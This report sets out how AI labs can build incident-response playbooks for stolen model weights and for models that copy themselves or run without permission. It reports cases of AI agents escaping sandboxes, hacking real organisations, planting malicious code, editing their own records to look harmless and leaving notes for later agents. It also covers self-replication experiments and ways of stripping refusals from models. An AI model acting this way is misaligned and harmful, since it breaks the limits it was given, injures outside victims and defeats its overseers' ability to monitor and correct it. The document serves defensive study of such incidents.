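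When an intruder is already copying weights, whether responders can keep watching depends on how long the copy will take. They can watch for an hour if a traffic limit means the copy will take nine days, but not if it will take two hours. As a middle course, staff can slow the connection to a crawl so that it looks like a network fault. A careful intruder may see through this, so it gains an hour or two at most.

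A usable rule is to cut off the intruder's access by default. Responders may watch only if a named person has approved it with an end time, and either the weights are out of the intruder's reach or the remaining copying time is several times longer than the watch. The end time matters because responders can easily keep putting off the cut. There is always more to learn by watching, and in the meantime nobody has to explain to the rest of the company why training has stopped.

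### Evidence and credentials

Responders should disconnect a compromised machine from the network but leave it switched on, because switching it off erases its working memory, which may hold the intruder's tools or an encryption key. They should then copy the disks and move the logs to a system the intruder never reached. Many companies delete detailed network records after a few weeks, so someone has to suspend the deletion on the first day. The team also needs its own model ready for the analysis, since commercial models may refuse questions full of attack code.

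Some evidence will be unreadable. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's security team tried to examine the memory card in the first recorder, but the data was encrypted. The company knew someone had planted a device but couldn't find out what it had captured. If staff can't tell whether weights were taken, the playbook should tell them to assume so until they have evidence otherwise.

Credentials that open the weight stores need replacing immediately. For the rest, it is usually better to work out what the intruder has first and then replace everything together, because an intruder who sees passwords failing one at a time will use the remaining ones to create new accounts.

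When a lab re-encrypts its checkpoints with a new key, it protects only the copies it still has. Anyone with the old key can still decrypt an encrypted copy that was stolen earlier. The lab therefore has to find and destroy every copy of the old key, including those in backups, or guard it indefinitely.

Staff should also change anything an outsider could guess, including model addresses, because new passwords won't help much if the next model is easy to find. Fortune reported that the Discord group that used Anthropic's Mythos model guessed its location from leaked information about the company's past practices.

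### What the holder can do

RAND identified only two things a thief needs besides the weights: computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The architecture offers little protection, since a thief might infer it from the weights. In 2024, RAND estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

Running a single copy also takes less hardware than it might seem. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, just enough to load the one-terabyte model. A thief would need a data centre only to run many copies. The assessment should estimate how many copies the likely holder could run, because one copy helping a criminal write malware is a different problem from 10,000 copies looking for weaknesses in hospitals and banks.

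Labs also keep checkpoints that have had no safety training. Stealing one of these may be closer in severity to stealing a safety-trained model than it looks, because a thief may be able to remove a trained model's refusals without making it less capable. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a November 2026 attack on Prime Intellect, a company that hosts open models. Someone replaced one of its models with a modified copy that refused almost nothing but scored the same as the original on two tests of ability.

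A lab should therefore rate any stolen checkpoint by what it can do once its refusals are removed. A checkpoint without safety training saves a competent thief perhaps a few days' work. The lack of safety training matters more after a public leak, because people who don't know how to modify a model can misuse it immediately. Even then the difference may not last, since one person can strip the refusals from a safety-trained model and share the result. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. A leaked version without safety training should make the first warnings more urgent, but it shouldn't move an otherwise weak model to the top of the severity scale.

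The lab may never have tested what an unreleased checkpoint can do. If it hasn't, the testing team should run its dangerous-ability tests on the lab's own copy that same day.

The rest of the assessment depends on who has the files. RAND's 2024 study sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation, and the playbook needs a different emphasis for each class.

| RAND's class (2024) | Rough resources for one operation | What it changes in the response |
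|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | The thief may boast or post the files, so quick removal requests have some chance |
| Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Decide in advance who answers a demand for money |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or someone with legitimate access | Ask cloud providers to look for a running copy, and keep the circle of informed staff small |
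| Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Expect more than one way in, and a copy that never appears in public |
| Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | Assume the intruder can read the responders' messages, and bring in the government at once |

The third class is the best choice for a first playbook because it includes insiders, calls for every step of the response, and is roughly the level that Thiergart thought most labs were only beginning to handle. A lab can then write a shorter variant for state attackers, with almost no removal requests and most of the effort spent on protecting the other checkpoints.

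The time and money in the table are 2024 figures, and AI agents have since made small teams faster. In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral disclosed that its agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Cathedral had raised $160 million, far more than a hobbyist would have (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Still, a lab that picks the third class should no longer count on attackers needing months of preparation, during which the lab might notice something.

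### Getting public copies taken down

When the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted them as a torrent. Torrent users download pieces of a file directly from one another, so there was no central host to ask to remove the files. Meta got the code-sharing site GitHub to take down a popular tool for downloading the weights, but the files kept spreading. About a week after the leak, a developer had written software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. By July, Meta was giving away the weights of the model's successor, Llama 2.

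In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, and people who tried it suspected that it came from Mistral, a French AI company. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model. He said the leaked version carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a copy. A lab that puts a different watermark in each customer's copy can trace a leak to the customer it came from.

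Mistral did not publicly demand that the files be removed. Mensch left a comment on the model's page suggesting that the poster might consider giving credit. The files were compressed. The largest was about 49 gigabytes, whereas a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter.

RAND counted one of these leaks, "and arguably two", as the irreversible leak of a leading model. Neither leak did much visible harm, but both models were far weaker than today's.

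The LLaMA and miqu leaks offer little hope of getting back every copy of leaked weights. They remain the main evidence on removal because the best-known leaks of 2026 did not involve weights. In March, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through what the OECD summary called a packaging error. The Mythos users in April had access to a model, but Fortune did not report that they copied it.

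Hosting platforms can still remove what they find objectionable. Stokel-Walker reported in November 2026 that Hugging Face had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others without safeguards stayed up. None of these models was stolen, but the case suggests that a platform may remove one listing and leave similar files up. A lab should therefore send the hashes and matrix shapes along with the link, so that the platform can also search for renamed and modified copies.

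Takedown requests are worth sending because they take little effort and may prevent thousands of casual downloads on the first day. But a legal threat also confirms that the files are genuine, so lawyers should write privately to the large platforms within the first hour and make no public threats. Once a torrent is circulating widely, they should stop pursuing takedowns for that checkpoint. The lab can then move those staff to issuing warnings, which may still do some good.

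### Whom to warn, and when to go public

Who is at risk depends on what the model does well. If it is good at hacking, they include the maintainers of widely used software, who might repair flaws before someone uses the model to find them. Cloud providers need a description of the model so they can look for a running copy, and other labs need to know how the thief got in, especially if they use the same supplier. The lab should send these private warnings, which are separate from any legal duty to notify a regulator, as soon as it has a serious suspicion. A false alarm would take some of the recipients' time, but waiting for proof could use up the only days they had to prepare.

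A public announcement is harder to time. Announcing early reaches people the lab didn't think to warn and stops rumours from spreading for lack of information. But the thief also learns that the lab has noticed, curious people go looking for the files, and the lab commits itself to claims it may have to withdraw. Waiting for confirmation makes the statement more accurate, but "not yet confirmed" can become an excuse for saying nothing.

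In the recorder case, OpenAI spoke publicly on 13 October, about two weeks after it found the device and four days after the arrest. That delay probably helped the investigators, and the danger was mostly to OpenAI. With stolen weights, much of the danger is to people outside the company, so the case for staying silent is weaker.

The lab may not get to choose the date of disclosure. Anthropic had already shut off Cathedral's access when a draft report shared with the Washington Post made the startup's findings public on 26 October. Users were discussing miqu's origin before Mistral confirmed it. CoSAI advises companies to prepare approved templates for such statements, which is sound advice if the templates have blanks for what the lab doesn't yet know.

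A reasonable rule would be to publish at once if copies are already public, and otherwise once staff confirm that the files are the lab's. The playbook should also set a deadline, perhaps 72 hours after the first serious suspicion, by which the incident commander must either publish or record why they are waiting and who agreed to it.

### Supporting a claim that the weights are safe

Most incidents will end with a lab saying that nobody took its weights, as both companies involved in the October events did. Their statements are worth reading closely.

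OpenAI reported no indication that anyone had improperly accessed or taken model weights, according to TechSpot's paraphrase. A recorder in a meeting room could not have copied a model, so the statement depends on how the engineer's own account was used. The engineer had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, so OpenAI would have to review about 15 months of that account's activity to support the statement, and its conclusion would be only as reliable as the logs for those months. OpenAI may have done this, but it hasn't published the details.

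Anthropic made the stronger claim that Cathedral's agents never reached model weights or source code. Chowdhary (2026) explained in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through ordinary third-party software for sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers. It said its agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and messages in which staff discussed advanced models.

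The route supports Anthropic's claim, since a lab has no reason to keep weights in its sales software. Anthropic also says Cathedral tried for days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed before it turned to the suppliers' tools. The fullest account of the response is the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which reports that Anthropic cut off access the same day, informed federal officials and disabled the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix.

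Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, which implies that the monitoring missed the rest. It also accused Cathedral of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the minimum, but if Anthropic doubts that account, it needs its own records from the machines that hold the weights to show where the agents stopped. Staff messages matter too, because employees sometimes paste passwords and file locations into them. Anthropic's claim is probably true, but outsiders can't verify it.

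A lab could do better by stating which systems it searched, for which dates, whether its logs would have recorded a copy and who checked the result. In the recorder case, the lab might report that staff had reviewed every file the engineer's account opened in the weight stores since July 2025, using logs the engineer couldn't alter, and that an outside firm had repeated the search. A lab that deletes its access logs after 90 days couldn't make that statement, so it has to decide well before an incident how long to keep them.

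## Writing the playbook for a model that copies itself or runs without permission

When a model copies itself or runs without permission, responders first need to know where its weights are and whose computers are running them. An agent found on someone else's server may be a full copy of the model, or it may be only a harness, a program that sends every query back to the model on the lab's servers. The server's owner would have trouble telling the two apart. The lab can shut off a harness in seconds by closing its account, but it can't do this to a full copy. The playbook should therefore start by sorting the incident into one of four cases.

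| Case | Typical sign | What stops it | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Running copy:** the weights are outside and in use | The activity continues after the lab cuts off access | Whoever controls the machines shuts them down and erases the files | Revoking access, or taking the public model offline |
| **Idle copy:** the weights are outside but nobody is running them | Records show a large transfer, with no activity afterwards | The host deletes the files before anyone loads them | Revoking access |
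| **Outside agent:** the harness is outside but calls the lab's servers | The agent's requests appear in the lab's logs | Revoking its accounts and keys | Shutting down one outside machine, if the harness also runs on others |
| **Internal run:** everything is still inside the lab | Jobs on the lab's chips that no member of staff started | Ending the jobs and replacing the credentials they used | Cutting the internet connection, which protects outsiders but leaves the agent running |

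The lab's request logs are the quickest way to tell a running copy from an outside agent. If the agent has posted a message on a public website, staff can search the logs for the same wording. A match means the lab's servers produced the message, so revoking the account should end the activity. If the activity continues after the lab revokes every account that could be responsible, some other computer is running a model.

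The model an agent installs on another machine may not be the lab's. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at the research group Palisade in which agents broke into a test server and installed a model there. Claude Opus 4.6 set up a working copy of Qwen, a model with public weights, in 81 per cent of the runs where it didn't refuse the task. An outside agent that did this could leave another model running after losing access to its own, so responders still have to check the machines the agent used.

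Staff who can't tell which case they face should still end suspicious jobs and revoke suspicious accounts. The lab can do both without asking anyone, and any activity that continues afterward must be coming from somewhere else.

### From stopping the run to isolating checkpoints

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) completed the first steps quickly on 28 July 2026, when it contained an incident within about an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the people running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI stopped every related test and disabled internal access to its most capable models. The agents had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July.

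AISI later found unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs of that test. Responders should likewise stop every run of the same kind, because runs other than the one that set off the alarm may also have taken unsanctioned actions. If the agents work in virtual machines, staff can suspend the machines instead of deleting them, which halts the agents and preserves the machines' memory as evidence.

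Responders cut model access by revoking the agent's accounts and keys, including any it created or stole, and blocking new jobs from loading the same checkpoint. They should coordinate this somewhere agents can't read, since a lab may have given its agents access to the chat and documents that staff use.

Isolating checkpoints means restricting who and what can open the files of the suspect model and every model trained from it. This is faster if few accounts had access to begin with. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort, begun in April, to reduce the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. The company also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Automated accounts are easy to overlook, and an agent using one has all its permissions.

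### Searching past runs

An agent caught today may have done the same thing months ago without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search for such cases that began on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Staff halted all hacking tests the same day, after seeing suspicious transcripts, and by Friday they had identified three incidents. On Monday they notified the security company Irregular, whose test environment was involved, and tried to contact the three organisations that Claude models had broken into.

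The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Only six led to a break-in, the earliest in April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

Spot checks can easily miss so few bad runs. A random 10 per cent sample would have had about a 47 per cent chance of including at least one of the six, and a 1 per cent sample about a 6 per cent chance. Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. A look-back search has to cover every run, so the lab needs stored transcripts and software that can read them all.

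It also needs a precise question. Anthropic first checked whether Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. It later searched recent internal tests for escapes from its own sandboxes and found none that reached forbidden external systems, although models had used various configuration mistakes. Neither search would necessarily uncover a stolen checkpoint. To look for self-exfiltration, staff would check records showing who opened the weight files, as well as records of large outgoing transfers and jobs without a known owner. Anthropic says that Claude didn't exfiltrate itself in any of the three incidents, and that these tests ran on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems.

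The notices went out three days after Anthropic identified the incidents, with a weekend in between. Some of the runs had extracted passwords and other credentials, which the owners had no reason to replace until someone told them. A playbook should set a deadline in hours for warning victims and name someone to do it on weekends.

### Shutting down outside copies and deciding when to resume

The lab can't switch off a copy running on someone else's hardware, so it has to persuade whoever controls the machines to do it. The request should include the file hashes, the size of the weights and any network addresses the copy has used. If responders know of several copies, they should ask the hosts to act simultaneously, for the same reason that they replace compromised passwords all at once. Hosts should save an image of each disk before erasing it, or nobody will be able to check whether the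 copy made others.

Staff also have to clear up what agents leave behind. In the AISI incident, one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that responders must eliminate the threat before they relax containment, or they will end up back where they started. The paper's concern is global catastrophes, but the same thing happened on a small scale when OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

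Anthropic resumed its work in stages. It restarted its internal hacking tests after adding a classifier that blocks an apparent escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside partners could restart theirs under new rules that require them to check before every test that the sandbox is sealed. At the end of August, some of the riskier training tasks were still on hold, waiting for staff to review them by hand.

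Another rule is to check that the challenge can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for a way around it. AISI's evidence only partly supports this. In several of its runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. It therefore makes sense to require that the task be repaired before work resumes, but that isn't enough. The person whose project is waiting should not approve the restart.

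### How a model differs from a human intruder

An agent works quickly and without breaks. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that an agent took over four and a half days, an average of nearly three a minute, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). Responders can't read and discuss each action at that pace, so they need permission to stop the activity first and read afterwards.

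A lab may also face hundreds of instances at once. Locking out one human intruder usually ends the intrusion, but when responders stop one agent, others can continue from its notes. Responders should compare the number of instances they have stopped with the number started, according to the lab's scheduling records, and treat the incident as ongoing while the numbers differ.

The records may also be false, as some were in the Hugging Face attack. In the AISI incident, when someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Responders should therefore save copies of public pages as soon as they find them, along with the lab's own logs.

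Finally, the lab's response tools may run on the suspect model. Cutting access to that model could disable the lab's log analysis during the incident, but leaving it running would mean the model analyzes logs of its own actions. A playbook should name a substitute from another developer, or at least from an unrelated family of models, and staff should rehearse with it. They should also check a sample of the substitute's findings by hand, because it can still make mistakes.

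### Where a copy could run

To find a running copy, responders need to know what hardware could hold it. A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. The minimum number of chips is the size of the weights divided by the memory of one chip, rounded up. One terabyte of weights divided by 80 gigabytes per chip is 12.5, so the copy needs at least 13 chips. These chips usually come eight to a server, so in practice the copy needs two servers. Their combined 1,280 gigabytes leaves some room for the working memory the model needs to handle requests.

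| Memory per chip | 1 terabyte of weights | Same model at 4 bits (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 gigabytes (Nvidia H100) | 13 chips | 7 chips |
| 141 gigabytes (Nvidia H200) | 8 chips | 4 chips |
| 288 gigabytes (Nvidia B300) | 4 chips | 2 chips |

These counts are minimums because they leave out working memory. The rule fits the experiments by Air and colleagues, who ran a model with about 119 gigabytes of weights on two 80-gigabyte chips.

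The estimate rules out laptops and nearly all office computers, which narrows the search to cloud companies, AI firms, universities and other organisations with data-centre hardware. There aren't many places to ask, though cloud companies may be limited in what they can see of their customers' work.

Compression and newer chips further increase the number of machines that could host the model. A single server with eight of the largest chips in the table has 2,304 gigabytes of memory, so it could hold two full-size copies or four compressed ones. A list of possible hosts that includes only clusters of two or more servers would omit such a server.

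Cost is a weak barrier. Air and colleagues put the rent for two 80-gigabyte chips at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, 16 chips cost about $1,000 to $1,500 a day, which a criminal group could easily afford.

The size of the model matters more than the type of chip. One of the models in the experiments, Qwen3.6-27B, runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, so a search for large clusters would miss it. The lab's inventory should therefore list the minimum hardware for every checkpoint, both at full size and compressed, so nobody has to work it out during an incident.

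### Could anyone stop copies that have spread?

In 2024 METR analysed a danger it called "rogue replication", in which agents obtain resources, copy themselves and evade shutdown. At the time, claims about whether models could do any of this rested largely on argument. In 2025 AISI's benchmark RepliBench split the task into obtaining resources, copying out weights, installing them on new hardware and remaining there. Air and colleagues recount that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. But RepliBench tested the parts separately, and a model that can do each one may still fail to carry out all of them together.

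Later in 2025, AISI found that the best models were good at the early stages of self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to install themselves and keep their access. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had no evidence of them trying to replicate spontaneously.

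The Palisade experiments of May 2026 combined the stages, and models had improved most at the later ones. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took control of the test server in all 36 runs but produced a working copy of Qwen in only two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, produced one in 29 of 36. Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights and got the copy working in 33 per cent of the runs where it didn't refuse. In a separate trial, it spread through three more servers in different countries in two hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt.

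Each copy took between 30 and 60 minutes to make. If every copy made another each hour, one would become 32 in five hours and 1,024 in ten. OpenAI took more than five hours to begin stopping its tests on 19 July.

Copies would spread more slowly outside the experiment, because each one needs a new server with suitable chips and a weakness the agent can exploit. Palisade supplied both, told the agent where to find the target and removed the usual defences. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with the right chips is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the outside security expert O'Reilly agreed that the result was probably a first but noted that malware "has been moving copies of itself around for decades". That is a fair reason not to treat the experiment as a revolution, though computer worms have also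 done enormous damage in that time. The experiment used models from early 2026 or before, and labs have built stronger ones since.

The most pessimistic evidence on stopping copies comes from Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper on what the United States could do alone, at short notice, against an AI spread across the world. The options are bleak:

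- **Nuclear explosions in space.** The electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics, but covering a tenth of the world's land at high strength would take about 150 detonations. Buildings might shield the computers anyway, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.
- **Shutting down the internet.** Nine of the 12 organisations that run the root of the internet's address book have their headquarters in the US. If all 12 went offline, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use stored numerical addresses instead. Physically disconnecting the whole network is impossible in any useful time.
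- **Releasing other AI programs.** These would hunt down the rogue copies or compete with them for computing power. They don't exist yet, and people might lose control of them too.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the copies, and someone would still have to remove them without the internet. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable answer.

But Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and considered only an AI that was already an imminent catastrophe or likely to become one. The paper has little on what a lab should do if it finds three copies on rented servers on the first afternoon. The evidence is more encouraging for copies that are still inside a lab. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), based on access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI,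 found that agents could plausibly start small unauthorised runs but could not make them highly robust. METR judged that they couldn't hide a large run from an active investigation or keep it going through a high-priority effort to shut it down. The July incident fits this so far, since the agents went unnoticed for days at a time but nobody has reported any surviving OpenAI's full response. METR also expected such runs to become substantially harder to stop within months.

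The two sides are therefore mostly describing different stages. A few copies of a very large model, all on identifiable servers, can probably be shut down if the hosts cooperate. Shutdown becomes much less likely once there are hundreds of copies, or once smaller models can do the same work on cheaper hardware. No good emergency measure exists if the first response fails, so starting that response hours sooner helps more than any later step.

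### Who may shut down a model that customers use

AISI could disable its most capable models quickly, partly because it had no paying customers for them. A lab that takes its main product offline loses a lot of money and interrupts the work of other organizations, perhaps including hospitals and emergency services. Somani and colleagues recommend containment measures that are "rapid and flexible", but a lab still has to decide who can use them.

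Taking the public model offline is seldom the right first step. It has no effect on a running or idle copy. An outside agent usually needs only its own accounts closed, and staff can end an internal run without touching the public service. The full shutdown makes sense when responders can't separate the agent's requests from those of real customers, or when the same dangerous behaviour is appearing in many customers' systems. A lab could divide the authority like this:

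| Step | Who may order it alone | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| End one run | The monitoring system or any on-call engineer | Some lost computing time |
| Stop all runs of one kind | On-call engineer | Delayed research |
| Cut off all internal use of a model | Incident commander | Much of the company's work slows down |
| Turn off a public model's agent features, such as running code | Incident commander | Some customers' products stop working |
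| Take the public model offline | A named executive or deputy, or the incident commander if neither answers within 15 minutes | Every customer loses the service |

Gruetzemacher instead proposes automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, like the trading halts on a stock exchange, and deliberate, authorised escalation for a hostile AI. The distinction is useful for planning, but responders may not know at the start which they face. OpenAI's staff, for example, initially treated their July incident as a software fault. Responders do know how much disruption each step will cause and whether they can reverse it, so those are better grounds for assigning authority.

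False alarms will be common because real incidents are rare. Suppose a monitor had caught all six bad runs in Anthropic's search and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the rest. Staff would have received 147 alerts, of which 4 per cent were real. At that rate, a company could reasonably end a run automatically on every alert, but it would lose customers if it took its public model offline each time.

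Staff can also get too used to false alarms. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed real flaws in its training tasks as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use too long. Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions of lost control encourage "crying wolf". A lab can reduce the problem by requiring a second kind of evidence before the more disruptive steps, such as network records that confirm what the transcript shows. It should also not punish people for pauses that turn out to be unnecessary, because that will make other engineers slower to act.

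A shared severity scale might help, but the published ones aren't precise enough yet. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposed warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (the means of control have failed). The Institute for Security and Technology, which published the scale, placed the July incidents at Level 2. Yet the scale lists three or more warning signs in a single case under Level 4, and the institute identified three in AISI's most serious case: unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation. The levels may work for tracking risk across the industry, but an engineer deciding whether to wake an executive needs an unambiguous threshold.

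Labs can also make the shutdown less disruptive by keeping an older model ready for customers to switch to. This model should come from a different family than the suspect model. Some customers should try the switch in advance, because software built around one model often breaks with another.

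## Agreeing in advance who acts: labs, cloud providers and governments

A lab can shut down its own machines without asking anyone. To stop a copy of the model on someone else's hardware, it needs the owner's cooperation or a court order, and it may also need a foreign government's help if the hardware is abroad. Those outside parties have their own customers and lawyers to consider, and whoever answers an emergency call can't tell whether the caller works for the lab. The lab has to agree with them before an incident on how to verify requests and who will act.

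The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that discussions of this subject often conflate. Information sharing is a continuing, mostly voluntary exchange of what companies, researchers and governments know about risks. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority that a particular event has happened. Incident response is containing the event and repairing the damage. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, warns that a duty to report incidents "does not automatically generate the capacity to respond to them".

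The Forum is right on this point, although it represents companies that would have to write the reports. California's AI law gives the state's emergency office no power to shut down a server, so even if a lab filed a complete report on a stolen checkpoint, the thief's copy would keep running. Federal capacity is also limited. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), published by the think tank CNAS, puts the annual budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at roughly $10 million, compared with about $88 million for the UK's AI Security Institute.

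### Who holds which lever

| Party | What it can see | What it can do | Where its reach ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | Its own logs and the model's abilities | Cut off access, identify a copy, explain the danger | Its own machines and accounts |
| Cloud provider | Who rents which chips, how they pay, how much data they move | Suspend a customer, preserve the disks | Its own customers, and seldom the contents of their machines |
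| Model-hosting site | Uploaded files and the accounts that posted them | Remove listings, block new uploads of the same files | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| Other labs | Traces of the same intruder on their own networks | Compare traces, pass on warnings | They have no authority over anyone else |
| Governments | Intelligence, police records, reports from other victims | Investigate, compel companies to act, contact foreign governments | Other countries' territory |

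The lab and the owner of the hardware need to be able to contact each other directly, because only the lab can say with confidence whether a suspicious file is its model, and only the owner can shut the hardware down. Relaying messages through a government will slow both of them down, but government involvement becomes essential when somebody refuses to help or when the thief's identity matters.

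The authorities can also require a provider to preserve records, which a lab can only request. Under US law, a provider that receives a preservation request from the government must keep the records it already holds for 90 days, which the government can extend by another 90, while investigators seek a warrant or court order. But the lab can go to court itself. US trade secret law allows a judge, in extraordinary circumstances, to order the seizure of property without warning its owner, to stop a stolen secret from spreading. The judge will want sworn evidence that the weights are secret and valuable and that the lab took reasonable steps to protect them. Lawyers can draft most of that evidence long before a theft.

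Hosting sites have a record of removing files, though their legal position is less clear. American copyright law has a fast takedown procedure, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, since a training process sets the numbers rather than a person. A lab should therefore also cite the site's own rules against stolen material, and ask the big sites in advance which argument they would accept.

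Another lab affected by the same incident may hold evidence that the first lacks, but it is easy to overlook because it is a competitor. OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered that they were dealing with the same incident through an exchange about stolen credentials, which neither had planned as an investigation.

### What to ask of a cloud provider

A cloud provider knows who rents each server, which chips it contains, how the customer pays and how much data goes in and out. It can usually tell how hard the chips are working, but normally not what they are computing, and a stolen model answering questions looks much like the open models that companies routinely run on the same hardware. If the customer encrypts its disks, the provider can't search them for the lab's files.

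The provider therefore depends on the lab to narrow the search. Suppose 5,000 of its customers rent at least one server with eight accelerators. If the lab says only that its model may be running somewhere, all 5,000 are candidates. If the lab adds that the theft happened nine days ago, the provider can start with customers who first rented such a server after that date, perhaps 200. If the lab also says that the thief must have brought in between 0.5 and 1.1 terabytes, perhaps 15 remain, few enough for staff to examine in an afternoon. A thief who used an older account, or hijacked an honest customer's, could escape the date filter, so if the short list turns up nothing, the provider should apply the size filter to all 5,000.

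The large cloud providers' standard terms generally let them suspend a customer whose activity threatens the security of others, often immediately. But the terms don't oblige a provider to do so on a lab's word, and it has good reason to hesitate, since the customer it suspends might be a hospital.

Disclosure is harder. In the US, the Stored Communications Act generally prevents a provider from handing over the contents of customers' files without the customer's consent or legal process. The provider may give a private company records about the customer, such as a name or network address, but it usually needs legal process before giving them to the government, unless it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. So a provider may be free to tell the lab who rented a server but not to volunteer the name to the police. Many providers promise their customers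 more confidentiality than the Act requires, and European data protection law requires a specific legal ground for passing on personal data.

A lab can avoid most of these problems by asking the provider to search its own systems and act on what it finds, without revealing anything about the customer. The lab needs the copy stopped and the evidence kept. It can leave the name to investigators. A usable request might read:

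> This is the incident commander at [lab]. Please confirm this request by calling the number in our agreement. On 3 March someone copied a model of about 1 terabyte from our network. We are confident that a copy was running at the attached network address at 14:20 UTC today, and think it probably still is. The model needs at least eight H200 chips, or four if compressed. The copy is attacking other companies. Please disconnect the server, keep its disks and memory, delete nothing, and search for other customers who contacted the same address. Please do not notify the customer before 20:00 UTC. File hashes and logs are attached. If we are wrong, we will cover the customer's losses under clause 6.

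The call back matters because criminals forge urgent requests. Bloomberg reported that in 2021 Apple and Meta gave customer data to hackers posing as police officers with an emergency. Someone who has broken into a lab, or an AI agent, could send a similar message from a real employee's account, asking the provider to shut down the lab's monitoring servers. The lab and the provider should exchange telephone numbers and agree on a way to verify callers that doesn't depend on email.

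The agreement includes the promise to cover losses because the provider bears the risk of a mistake while the lab gets most of the benefit. Lawyers can spend weeks negotiating that clause, which is fine when there is no emergency. They can also address a conflict of interest peculiar to this industry. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out computing power and develop AI models, so a lab may have to describe its most valuable secret to a rival's subsidiary or sister team. The agreement should restrict those details to the provider's security staff.

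### What the law requires a lab to report

Three sets of rules matter most for the largest labs at the end of 2026. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, is voluntary. Companies may show compliance with the underlying AI Act in other ways, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on the explanatory website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state opened its registration portal in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

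| Rule | Does weight theft count if nobody is hurt? | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, and so does self-exfiltration | Five days for exfiltrated weights and other serious cybersecurity breaches. Two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental rights | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
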